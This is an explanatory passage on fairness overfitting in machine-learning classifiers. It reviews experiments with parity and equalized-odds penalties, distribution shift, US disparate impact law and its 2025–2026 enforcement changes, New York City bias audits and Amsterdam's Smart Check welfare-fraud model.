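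A penalty for violating equalized odds therefore falls to zero on the training data once the network has memorised the labels, even if the network treats men and women very differently on new cases. A parity penalty still applies because the gap of 0.30 remains, and the network can reduce that gap only by misclassifying some training cases. By Zhao and Gordon's result, closing the gap completely requires an error rate of at least 15% on this file, for instance 15 wrongly refused men and 15 wrongly approved women.

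This makes it harder to overlook a parity violation, but it doesn't prevent overfitting. A flexible enough network can memorise those 30 exceptions just as it memorised the labels. The exceptions contain no useful information about new applicants, so the gap may return.

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) give some evidence for this difference between the criteria in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. They used neural networks more complex than the data needed, so that the networks would overfit. On Adult, they required the rate of favourable predictions for each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) to be at least 80% of the overall rate. On COMPAS, they used a form of equal opportunity that limits how far the true positive rate of any of these groups may exceed the overall true positive rate.

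Without any fairness constraint, the Adult network misclassified 10.2% of its training cases and 15.6% of its test cases. Its largest violation of the parity rule was almost the same in training (0.077) and testing (0.075). The COMPAS network misclassified 21.6% of its training cases and 35.3% of its test cases, and its largest violation of equal opportunity rose from 0.004 to 0.046. This fits the memorisation argument, since the COMPAS network looked fair only on the data whose labels it had fitted. But Adult also had eight times as many training cases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fairness criterion.

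### Penalties on X-rays and faces

*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) is the best-known warning about fairness overfitting in large networks, and it predates the concept's formal definition. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues tested fairness penalties on medical images and face recognition. For the medical task, they trained a network to detect five conditions using CheXpert, a collection of more than 220,000 chest X-rays.

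They measured unfairness as the difference between men and women in AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients within each sex, and it can be equal for both even when their selection rates differ widely. The penalties targeted the average loss in each group, equalized odds, and disparate impact rather than AUC. Disparate impact is a form of parity because it compares the groups' average scores as a ratio. The table gives AUC gaps averaged over the five conditions.

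| Penalty | Data used for the penalty | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | Training | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds | Training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact | Training | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss | Validation | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalized odds | Validation | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
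| Disparate impact | Validation | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

Every network looked fair on the training data, but only the equal-loss penalty reduced the average gap on the test data. For consolidation, a lung condition, this penalty reduced the AUC gap between the sexes from 0.088 to 0.016 but increased the differences between age groups.

Cherepanova and colleagues explain the failures by overfitting. They argue that a network that fits its training data almost perfectly has very little left to penalise. When they applied the penalty to held-out data instead, the network overfitted those data too. The first point holds for equal loss and equalized odds but not for disparate impact. In the lending example, a network that has memorised every label still approves half as many women as men, so a disparate impact penalty would still affect its training.

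The test set is also a weak basis for these conclusions, because it contains only 234 images. If 15 of about 117 patients of each sex have a condition and the true AUC is 0.85, the difference in AUC between the sexes has a standard error of about 0.09. That is larger than any difference between methods in the table, although averaging over five conditions removes some of the noise. On the validation set, which has about 45,000 images, the networks with a penalty on the training data had average gaps between 0.005 and 0.011, compared with 0.007 for the baseline, so the penalties neither helped nor hurt much there.

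Part of the problem was the choice of penalty. When Cherepanova and colleagues applied the penalties to the validation data, the AUC gap on those data rose slightly, and they conclude that the penalties are bad proxies for the measure they wanted to equalise. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) also reports a mismatch between fairness measures on DDI, one of its medical image datasets, where the method with the smallest AUC gap did not have the smallest parity gap.

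The face recognition experiments are a clearer case of fairness failing to generalise. Cherepanova and colleagues changed the training so that the network separated women's faces from one another more strongly. On new photos of people it had seen in training, this reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On people it had never seen, the gap grew from 4.2 to 8.1 points. The network had learned to tell apart the women in its training data, which did not help it with other women.

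### Separate data and smaller adjustments

Cotter and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, which extends the idea behind Woodworth's two-step procedure to many kinds of constraint. The lender splits its data in two. It uses one half to fit the model and the other to check the fairness constraints and adjust how heavily training penalises each violation. If the lender imposes four constraints, it uses the second half to set only a handful of numbers, so it has much less opportunity to overfit the constraints. Cotter and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this overfitting has a bound that does not depend on the model's complexity.

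The experiments compared a simplified version, without the guarantee, with using all the data for both purposes. The table shows averages over 100 runs. Each pair lists the result with shared data first and separate data second. A negative violation means the model satisfied every constraint by some margin.

| Dataset | Fairness measure | Largest test violation | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Parity, 80% rule | 0.011 / 0.005 | 15.6% / 16.9% |
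| COMPAS | Equal opportunity | 0.038 / 0.004 | 35.3% / 37.8% |
| Communities and Crime | False positive rates | 0.022 / −0.008 | 17.3% / 19.9% |
| Business matching | True positive rates and accuracy | 0.073 / 0.072 | 22.2% / 22.1% |

Using separate data for the constraint clearly helped on the first three datasets but made no difference on the fourth, a Google dataset for deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business. It also raised the error rate, as expected when only half the data are available for fitting the model. On Adult, the constraint with shared data had already reduced the violation from 0.075 to 0.011 without losing accuracy. Splitting the data reduced it by another 0.006 but added 1.3 percentage points of error. A lender might do just as well by using all its data and setting a slightly stricter constraint, but the experiment did not test this.

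Cotter and colleagues succeeded with separate data and Cherepanova and colleagues failed, but the two results are compatible. Cotter and colleagues used the second dataset only to set the strength of each penalty, while Cherepanova and colleagues used it to train millions of parameters directly. A large network can fit a dataset used this way, so the dataset no longer serves as held-out data.

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, respond to Cherepanova's findings by adjusting far fewer parameters. They train a network normally, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer with a fairness penalty on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples for every combination of group and label.

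Retraining only the last layer can work only if the earlier layers have already learned the necessary features during ordinary training. Mao and colleagues checked this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. The task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the images showed blond men. The ordinary network classified 94.6% of test images correctly, but only 26.8% in its worst group. They retrained the last layer on 428 images that showed only hair, with equal numbers from each group. On other hair-only images, accuracy in the worst group was 86.3%. The earlier layers had evidently learned to recognise hair colour, but the original last layer had used that information poorly.

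In the main comparison, retraining only the last layer did better than penalising the whole network on all three fairness measures: equalized odds, equal accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-off group. It also left a smaller difference between training and test results. Mao and colleagues left out demographic parity because it cannot distinguish qualified people from others in the same group. Their results therefore provide little evidence about parity overfitting, although the idea of adjusting fewer parameters should apply to it too.

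### When parity training follows the larger group

Parity training can favour one group even without overfitting, as in the earlier example where women made up 10% of the applicants and all the lender's errors fell on them. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) prove in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* that if the features fully determine the label and one group makes up more than half the population, the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity exactly selects every group at the larger group's base rate.

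Even when parity holds only approximately, each group's selection rate must be close to the larger group's base rate if the larger group makes up enough of the population. The difference is at most about 2.7 times the parity gap when the larger group's share is 80%, but this bound rises to 51 times the gap, too loose to be useful, when the share is 51%.

To see whether real networks behave this way, Lei and colleagues made versions of COMPAS in which 80% of the defendants were non-white and versions of Adult in which 80% of the people were men. The table shows how often the network predicted the negative label, which means no reoffending in COMPAS and an income of $50,000 or less in Adult.

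| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Parity gap | Negative predictions, larger group | Negative predictions, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, ordinary | 68.0% | 0.287 | 46.0% | 74.7% |
| COMPAS, parity penalty | 66.8% | 0.027 | 46.3% | 49.0% |
| COMPAS, penalty and reweighting | 66.0% | 0.009 | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| Adult, ordinary | 85.1% | 0.183 | 74.0% | 92.3% |
| Adult, parity penalty | 83.2% | 0.023 | 75.0% | 77.3% |
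| Adult, penalty and reweighting | 82.5% | 0.012 | 83.4% | 84.6% |

On COMPAS, the parity penalty raised the share of white defendants predicted to reoffend from 25% to 51% and left the predictions for other defendants almost unchanged. Accuracy and the parity gap alone would not show this. The last row for each dataset gives results for the remedy that Lei and colleagues propose, which reweights the groups during training to prepare the network for less favourable mixtures of them. With this method, the two groups' positive prediction rates converge roughly midway between their original values.

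The effect can give an organisation a reason not to take part in joint training. Lei and colleagues simulated four organisations that train a shared model on the Adult dataset without pooling their records. Women made up 80% of the people in one organisation and 20% in the other three. With a parity penalty, the shared model classified 74.8% of the people in the first organisation correctly, compared with 79.0% for a fair model that the organisation trained only on its own 3,000 cases. With reweighting, the shared model reached 79.3%.

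This is another reason why balanced batches can change a network's behaviour without affecting overfitting. When each group supplies half of every batch, there is no longer a majority group for the predictions to follow.

### Interpreting benchmark results

These experiments can refute general claims. For example, a single network with a small training gap and a large test gap shows that fairness in training does not guarantee fairness on new people. They can also compare methods under the same conditions, but the ranking depends on those conditions. A method that overfits twice as much as ordinary training at one penalty strength might overfit less at another. Laakom and colleagues took their network designs and settings from an earlier benchmark.

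*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained 1,650 models with parity penalties of many strengths, some of which rewarded a gap rather than punishing it. It measured each model's gap on a separate sample of 10,000 cases. Also recording each model's gap on its training data would show how overfitting changes as the penalty gets stronger.

The number of training runs can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. For the largest COMPAS training set, each of the 21 draws by Laakom and colleagues takes 5,000 people from a file of at most 7,214, so two draws share at least 69% of their people on average. For Adult, the overlap is at least 82%. Agreement between 1,050 runs therefore shows that a result is stable within one file, but it is much weaker evidence about another county or decade.

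Random splits isolate overfitting, but they leave out other causes of a larger gap. For example, a lender's future applicants may differ from its past ones, and then the gap can grow even if the model did not overfit.

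## Selection rates in deployed systems and changing populations

A lender that trains a model on last year's applicants will use it on this year's, who may have different incomes, debts and jobs. The parity gap can then change even if the model did not overfit. To keep the two causes apart, one can split the change in the gap:

gap in use − training gap = (gap on fresh data from the old population − training gap) + (gap in use − gap on fresh data from the old population)

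The first bracket is the change in the gap due to overfitting, and the second is the change due to the new population. Suppose the gap is 0.01 on the training data, 0.04 on last year's applicants held out from training, and 0.09 on this year's applicants. Overfitting then accounts for 0.03 of the 0.08 increase, and the new population accounts for 0.05.

The fairness generalisation error is the average of the first bracket over training runs, so even if a lender proved that it is zero, the gap in this example would still rise from 0.01 to 0.06. The brackets can also have opposite signs and cancel. The three samples should be about the same size, because small samples inflate measured gaps. A lender that held out no applicants from training knows only the sum of the brackets.

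Some changes in the population don't affect the parity gap. If more women apply but the men and women who apply are otherwise like last year's, both selection rates stay the same. The gap also stays the same if a recession makes people with the same features less likely to repay, because the model's decisions don't depend on what happens afterwards (although its error rates do, so equalized odds may fail). The parity gap changes when the features of men or women change. For example, the rule that approves everyone who earns more than $40,000 approves 60% of men and 30% of women. If wages rise so that 70% of men and 55% of women earn that much, the gap halves even though the rule is the same.

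### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

The US legal doctrine closest to demographic parity is *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended this. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe how courts apply it to hiring under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The plaintiff first shows that the practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need. To win, the plaintiff then has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer just as well without undue hardship.

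The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Unlike exact parity, the rule allows some inequality, but because it uses a ratio, even a tiny difference in rates can violate it when selections are rare. The guidelines also account for chance, so a ratio below 0.8 may not count as evidence if the numbers are small, and a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is statistically significant.

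A company that fails the four-fifths rule can still win the case. In the earlier hiring example, a company tested 100 men and 100 women and hired 50 of the men and 30 of the women, so the ratio of selection rates was 0.6. If the test is accurate, the company has a good defence at the second step, and the other side may find no alternative that works as well. If the questions favour men, a test without those questions is an obvious alternative. Unlike demographic parity, the doctrine can therefore treat two companies with the same selection rates differently, depending on why the rates for men and women differ.

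US law also limits how employers can enforce parity. The most accurate classifiers under a parity constraint generally use a different cut-off for each group, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to set different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. The law is less clear on models whose developers used sex in a training penalty but not as an input.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

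Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 set out to limit disparate impact liability. The Justice Department quotes its objection that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. In June 2026 the department published a legal opinion that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. On the department's reading, an employer only has to show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The person suing must show that the specific practice caused the difference and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal outcomes.

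Other parts of the government followed:

| Body | Step in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Education Department | Rescinded its disparate impact rule for schools in July |
| Office of Personnel Management | Removed the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring regulations, effective 31 July |
| Federal Trade Commission | Stopped bringing disparate impact cases in August |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Planned to rescind its version of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027 |

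The Education Department rescinded a disparate impact rule (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), OPM removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring regulations (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*), and the FTC abandoned disparate impact for discrimination cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives the EEOC's timetable but stresses that the dates are only projections. The EEOC later sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but it had apparently not issued a final rule by early December 2026.

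Congress wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII in 1991, and it remains law. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it despite the Justice Department's opinion. Without the guidelines, employers would lose an official method for proving that a test is job-related. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion has left employers less sure whether to keep checking their own hiring for this kind of discrimination.

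In July 2026 the EEOC moved to end the yearly reports on workforce make-up that tens of thousands of private employers must file, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Those reports count employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates. A less prominent proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow selection procedures to be analysed by race, sex and ethnicity. This matters more for measuring parity, because without such records a company can't find out its own selection rates for each group.

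The Supreme Court has taken a case that depends on a comparison very like demographic parity, though it concerns intentional discrimination and not disparate impact. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, accuse the school district of designing an admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American children. A court originally dismissed the case because Asian Americans were not underrepresented among those admitted compared with their share of applicants. The justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy targeted it. If not, a policy could meet the representation version of parity and still count as discriminatory because of its purpose.

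### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion decisions, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer has to publish a summary that includes these ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

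If the tool produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample and compares those shares. This can miss the disparity that applicants experience. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, and that tenth contains 16 men and 4 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

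Auditors normally use historical data from real applicants. An employer can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several employers using the same tool, but pooling can create or hide a disparity. For example, suppose one employer has 800 male and 200 female applicants and selects half of each group, while another has 200 male and 800 female applicants and selects a tenth of each group. Both have exact parity, yet the pooled selection rates are 42% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

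One selection in a small group can also change the impact ratio a lot. The city's rules let the auditor leave out a category with less than 2% of the people in the data, but a small audit can still include very small groups. In a hypothetical audit of 2,000 applicants, the tool selects 300 of the 1,200 people in the largest group and 8 of the 40 in the smallest. The rates are 25% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.80. One more selection in the small group would raise it to 0.90, and one fewer would lower it to 0.70.

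The usual way to express this uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately

√( (1 − 0.20)/8 + (1 − 0.25)/300 ) = 0.32

Nearly all of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the 8 people selected in the small group. The 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 1.50, so the tool could be selecting the small group at less than half the rate of the large one, or it could be favouring the small group. If every count were a hundred times larger, in an audit of 200,000 people, the interval would be 0.75 to 0.85, which is still too wide to determine whether the ratio is above or below four-fifths.

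Using the highest measured rate as the reference biases impact ratios downward. Seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes make 14 combined groups. If each has 100 applicants and a true selection rate of 20%, the highest measured rate will typically be around 27% and the lowest around 13%. The lowest impact ratio is then about 0.5, even though the true selection rates are equal.

Few audits were available to examine. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law also requires. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. This discretion makes the published ratios a poor sample, because an employer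 with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply to it. Official checks were also weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

These audits have a more basic limitation for studying fairness overfitting, because the city does not require employers to publish the tool's impact ratio on its training data. One of the two terms on the left-hand side of the decomposition is therefore missing. The historical data may even include people the developers trained the tool on.

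### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud comes closer to supplying the missing comparison, because the city tested the model for bias both before and during its use on live applications. Testing for bias at all was unusual. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contrasts the city with Rotterdam, which had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and with France's social security agency, which had never audited its model for bias.

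The Dutch government's public register of algorithms describes the pilot, which ran from April to July 2023. The Smart Check model used 15 data points to label each application for social assistance as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. The city had trained the model on historical data about which applications required further investigation. The favourable prediction is "not worth investigating".

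For a joint investigation published in 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and data on how it evaluated real applicants. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary, the city revised the model after tests revealed biased results, but some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. For the revision, the city had reweighted the cases in the training data. According to the Pulitzer Center, which republished the investigation, the city concluded that the system was still neither fair nor effective. The city then abandoned the project.

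The dispute was mainly about people whom the model wrongly flagged. The rate of wrongful flags is an error rate, which depends on what investigations find, so the case is more relevant to criteria like equalized odds than to demographic parity.

Fairness overfitting is one possible explanation for why the model looked acceptable in testing and then failed on new people. The city revised the model in response to its test results, and once developers use a test set to choose between versions, a good result on it is partly luck. Overfitting of this kind would also show up on other historical applications that nobody had used in development.

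A change in population is at least as plausible an explanation. If staff had investigated only the applications they found suspicious, the historical data would describe those applicants, whereas the pilot covered new ones. The revised model would then do well on held-out historical cases and badly on live ones, and this gap would persist as more live cases came in.

The pilot may also have been too short to measure the bias well. Suppose it included 100 men and 100 women whose applications were in order, and the model flagged 30 of the men and 40 of the women. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 23 points, so chance could explain it. If the pilot had continued, a difference due to chance would probably have shrunk.

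A fourth possibility is that the revision itself shifted the bias from another characteristic to sex. Weights that reduce the gap on one characteristic can increase it on another, as happened in the chest X-ray experiment. In that case, the bias against women would already have been visible in the revised model's training data.

The outcome of the pilot fits all four explanations. Deciding between them would require the rates of wrongful flags for men and women, and the number of people each rate is based on, for the original and revised models on the training data and for the revised model on unused historical cases and live cases. Even then, a single four-month pilot could not show whether a difference on live cases was lasting or specific to that spring's applicants. The case is good evidence that passing a bias test before deployment does not guarantee fair results afterwards, but it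 does not show how much of the failure was due to overfitting.

### Training for other populations

If developers expect the population to change, they can try to train a model whose gap stays small in many possible populations. Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, were among the first to do this. They began with a classifier that an existing fairness method had produced for COMPAS. Its parity gap on the training data was at most 0.02. When they reweighted the same defendants, the gap rose to at least 0.2, even though each feature's individual distribution looked almost the same.

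Suppose a lender records whether applicants own their home and whether they have a permanent job, and approves those who have both or neither. Half of men and half of women own a home, half of each sex have a permanent job, and the two features are independent within each sex, so the approval rate is 50% for both sexes. Now suppose the data are reweighted so that 60% of men and 40% of women have both or neither, while half of each sex still own a home and half still have a permanent job. The approval rates become 60% for men and 40% for women, but an analyst who monitors one feature at a time would see no change.

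Mandal and colleagues used linear programs to search for damaging weights, so their result shows what could happen to a classifier, not what usually happens. Their training method is a game like the one in Agarwal's method, except that the opponent also looks for the weights under which the current classifier is least accurate or violates parity most.

The fairness guarantee depends on which weights the opponent may choose. The paper's formal definition allows any weights, which is too broad, because the opponent could put all the weight on one approved man and one refused woman, giving a gap of 1. Only a classifier that makes the same decision about everybody avoids this, so a useful definition has to limit how far the weights may depart from equality. Mandal and colleagues report that their classifiers stayed fairer than existing ones for a large class of reweighted test sets, and that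 greater robustness reduced accuracy, as this argument would suggest.

In *There is no trade-off*, Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) examined whether a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate once the population changes. They studied parity of risk, which requires equal average loss in each group and differs from demographic parity. Suppose women make up 10% of a lender's training data but half of its future applicants. A model of limited flexibility will fit the men well and the women poorly. Requiring equal risk forces it to do better on the women, who will soon count for more in its overall accuracy. But the constraint can produce the best model for the future population only if that model has equal risk in both groups. If the best model misclassifies 20% of women and 10% of men because women's repayment is harder to predict, requiring equal risk rules it out.

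Later work focuses more on predicting and diagnosing the failure than on new training methods. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives limits on how much a fairness violation can grow when the population changes by a limited amount. For demographic parity, if replacing at most 5% of the men and 5% of the women would turn the old population into the new one, neither selection rate can move by more than 5 percentage points, so the gap between them can grow by at most 10. This holds for any fixed classifier, however it was trained. In the example with homes and jobs, a tenth of each sex changes, so the gap can grow by up to 20 percentage points, and it grows by the full 20. The weakness of such a limit is that it requires a forecast of how much the population will change.

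In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) used statistical tests to find which relationships between groups, features and labels differed between two medical settings. The changes were more complicated than the single, clean kinds that most methods assume, so a method designed for one kind may not help. Ding and colleagues had similarly found in their census data that a classifier that met a fairness criterion in one US state often failed to meet it in another.

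### Audits with little data or access

All of these comparisons require data, and outsiders usually have little. The problem is worst at the last step of a disparate impact case, where the person suing must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Taken literally, this requirement means that they must train an alternative to the employer's model without the employer's computing power or data. Cen and colleagues propose a way to prove that an alternative exists with fewer resources.

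Every possible model can be plotted by its parity gap and its prediction loss. The *Pareto frontier* is the line of models for which neither quantity can be reduced without increasing the other. An employer's model on the frontier has no less discriminatory alternative of equal performance, while a model well away from it has many. Determining whether such alternatives exist therefore depends on locating the frontier, which does not require inspecting the internals of the employer's model.

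Finding the frontier by brute force would require training many large models. Cen and colleagues instead derive a formula that gives an upper limit on it from model size and the amount of training data. The plaintiff trains small models, perhaps as few as seven, fits the formula to their results, and calculates where the frontier should lie for a model as large as the employer's. The plaintiff also needs test data, and the employer would have to supply a small part of the training data and estimates of the size of the contested model and of its training set.

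Because the formula gives an upper limit on the loss, an employer's model whose loss exceeds the limit for its parity gap must have a better alternative, provided that the formula and the fit are right. A loss below the limit does not rule out a better alternative. The derivation also assumes a particular data-generating process, and the experiments used synthetic data. The formula still worked in these experiments when some of the assumptions failed, but this does not show that it would predict the behaviour of a commercial system that scores video interviews.

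A court might not accept the argument. Cen and colleagues want plaintiffs to show that an alternative exists instead of having to produce one. In its 2026 opinion, however, the Justice Department asks the plaintiff to identify a workable alternative that is equally effective, and an employer cannot install a point on a calculated curve.

Overfitting is a problem at this stage too. Someone who trains many candidate models and presents the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on the test data has selected it partly by chance, just as a lender does in training. The employer could rightly object that the alternative may be no fairer than its own model. Both sides would have to compare the two models on applicants whose data neither side had used to choose its model.
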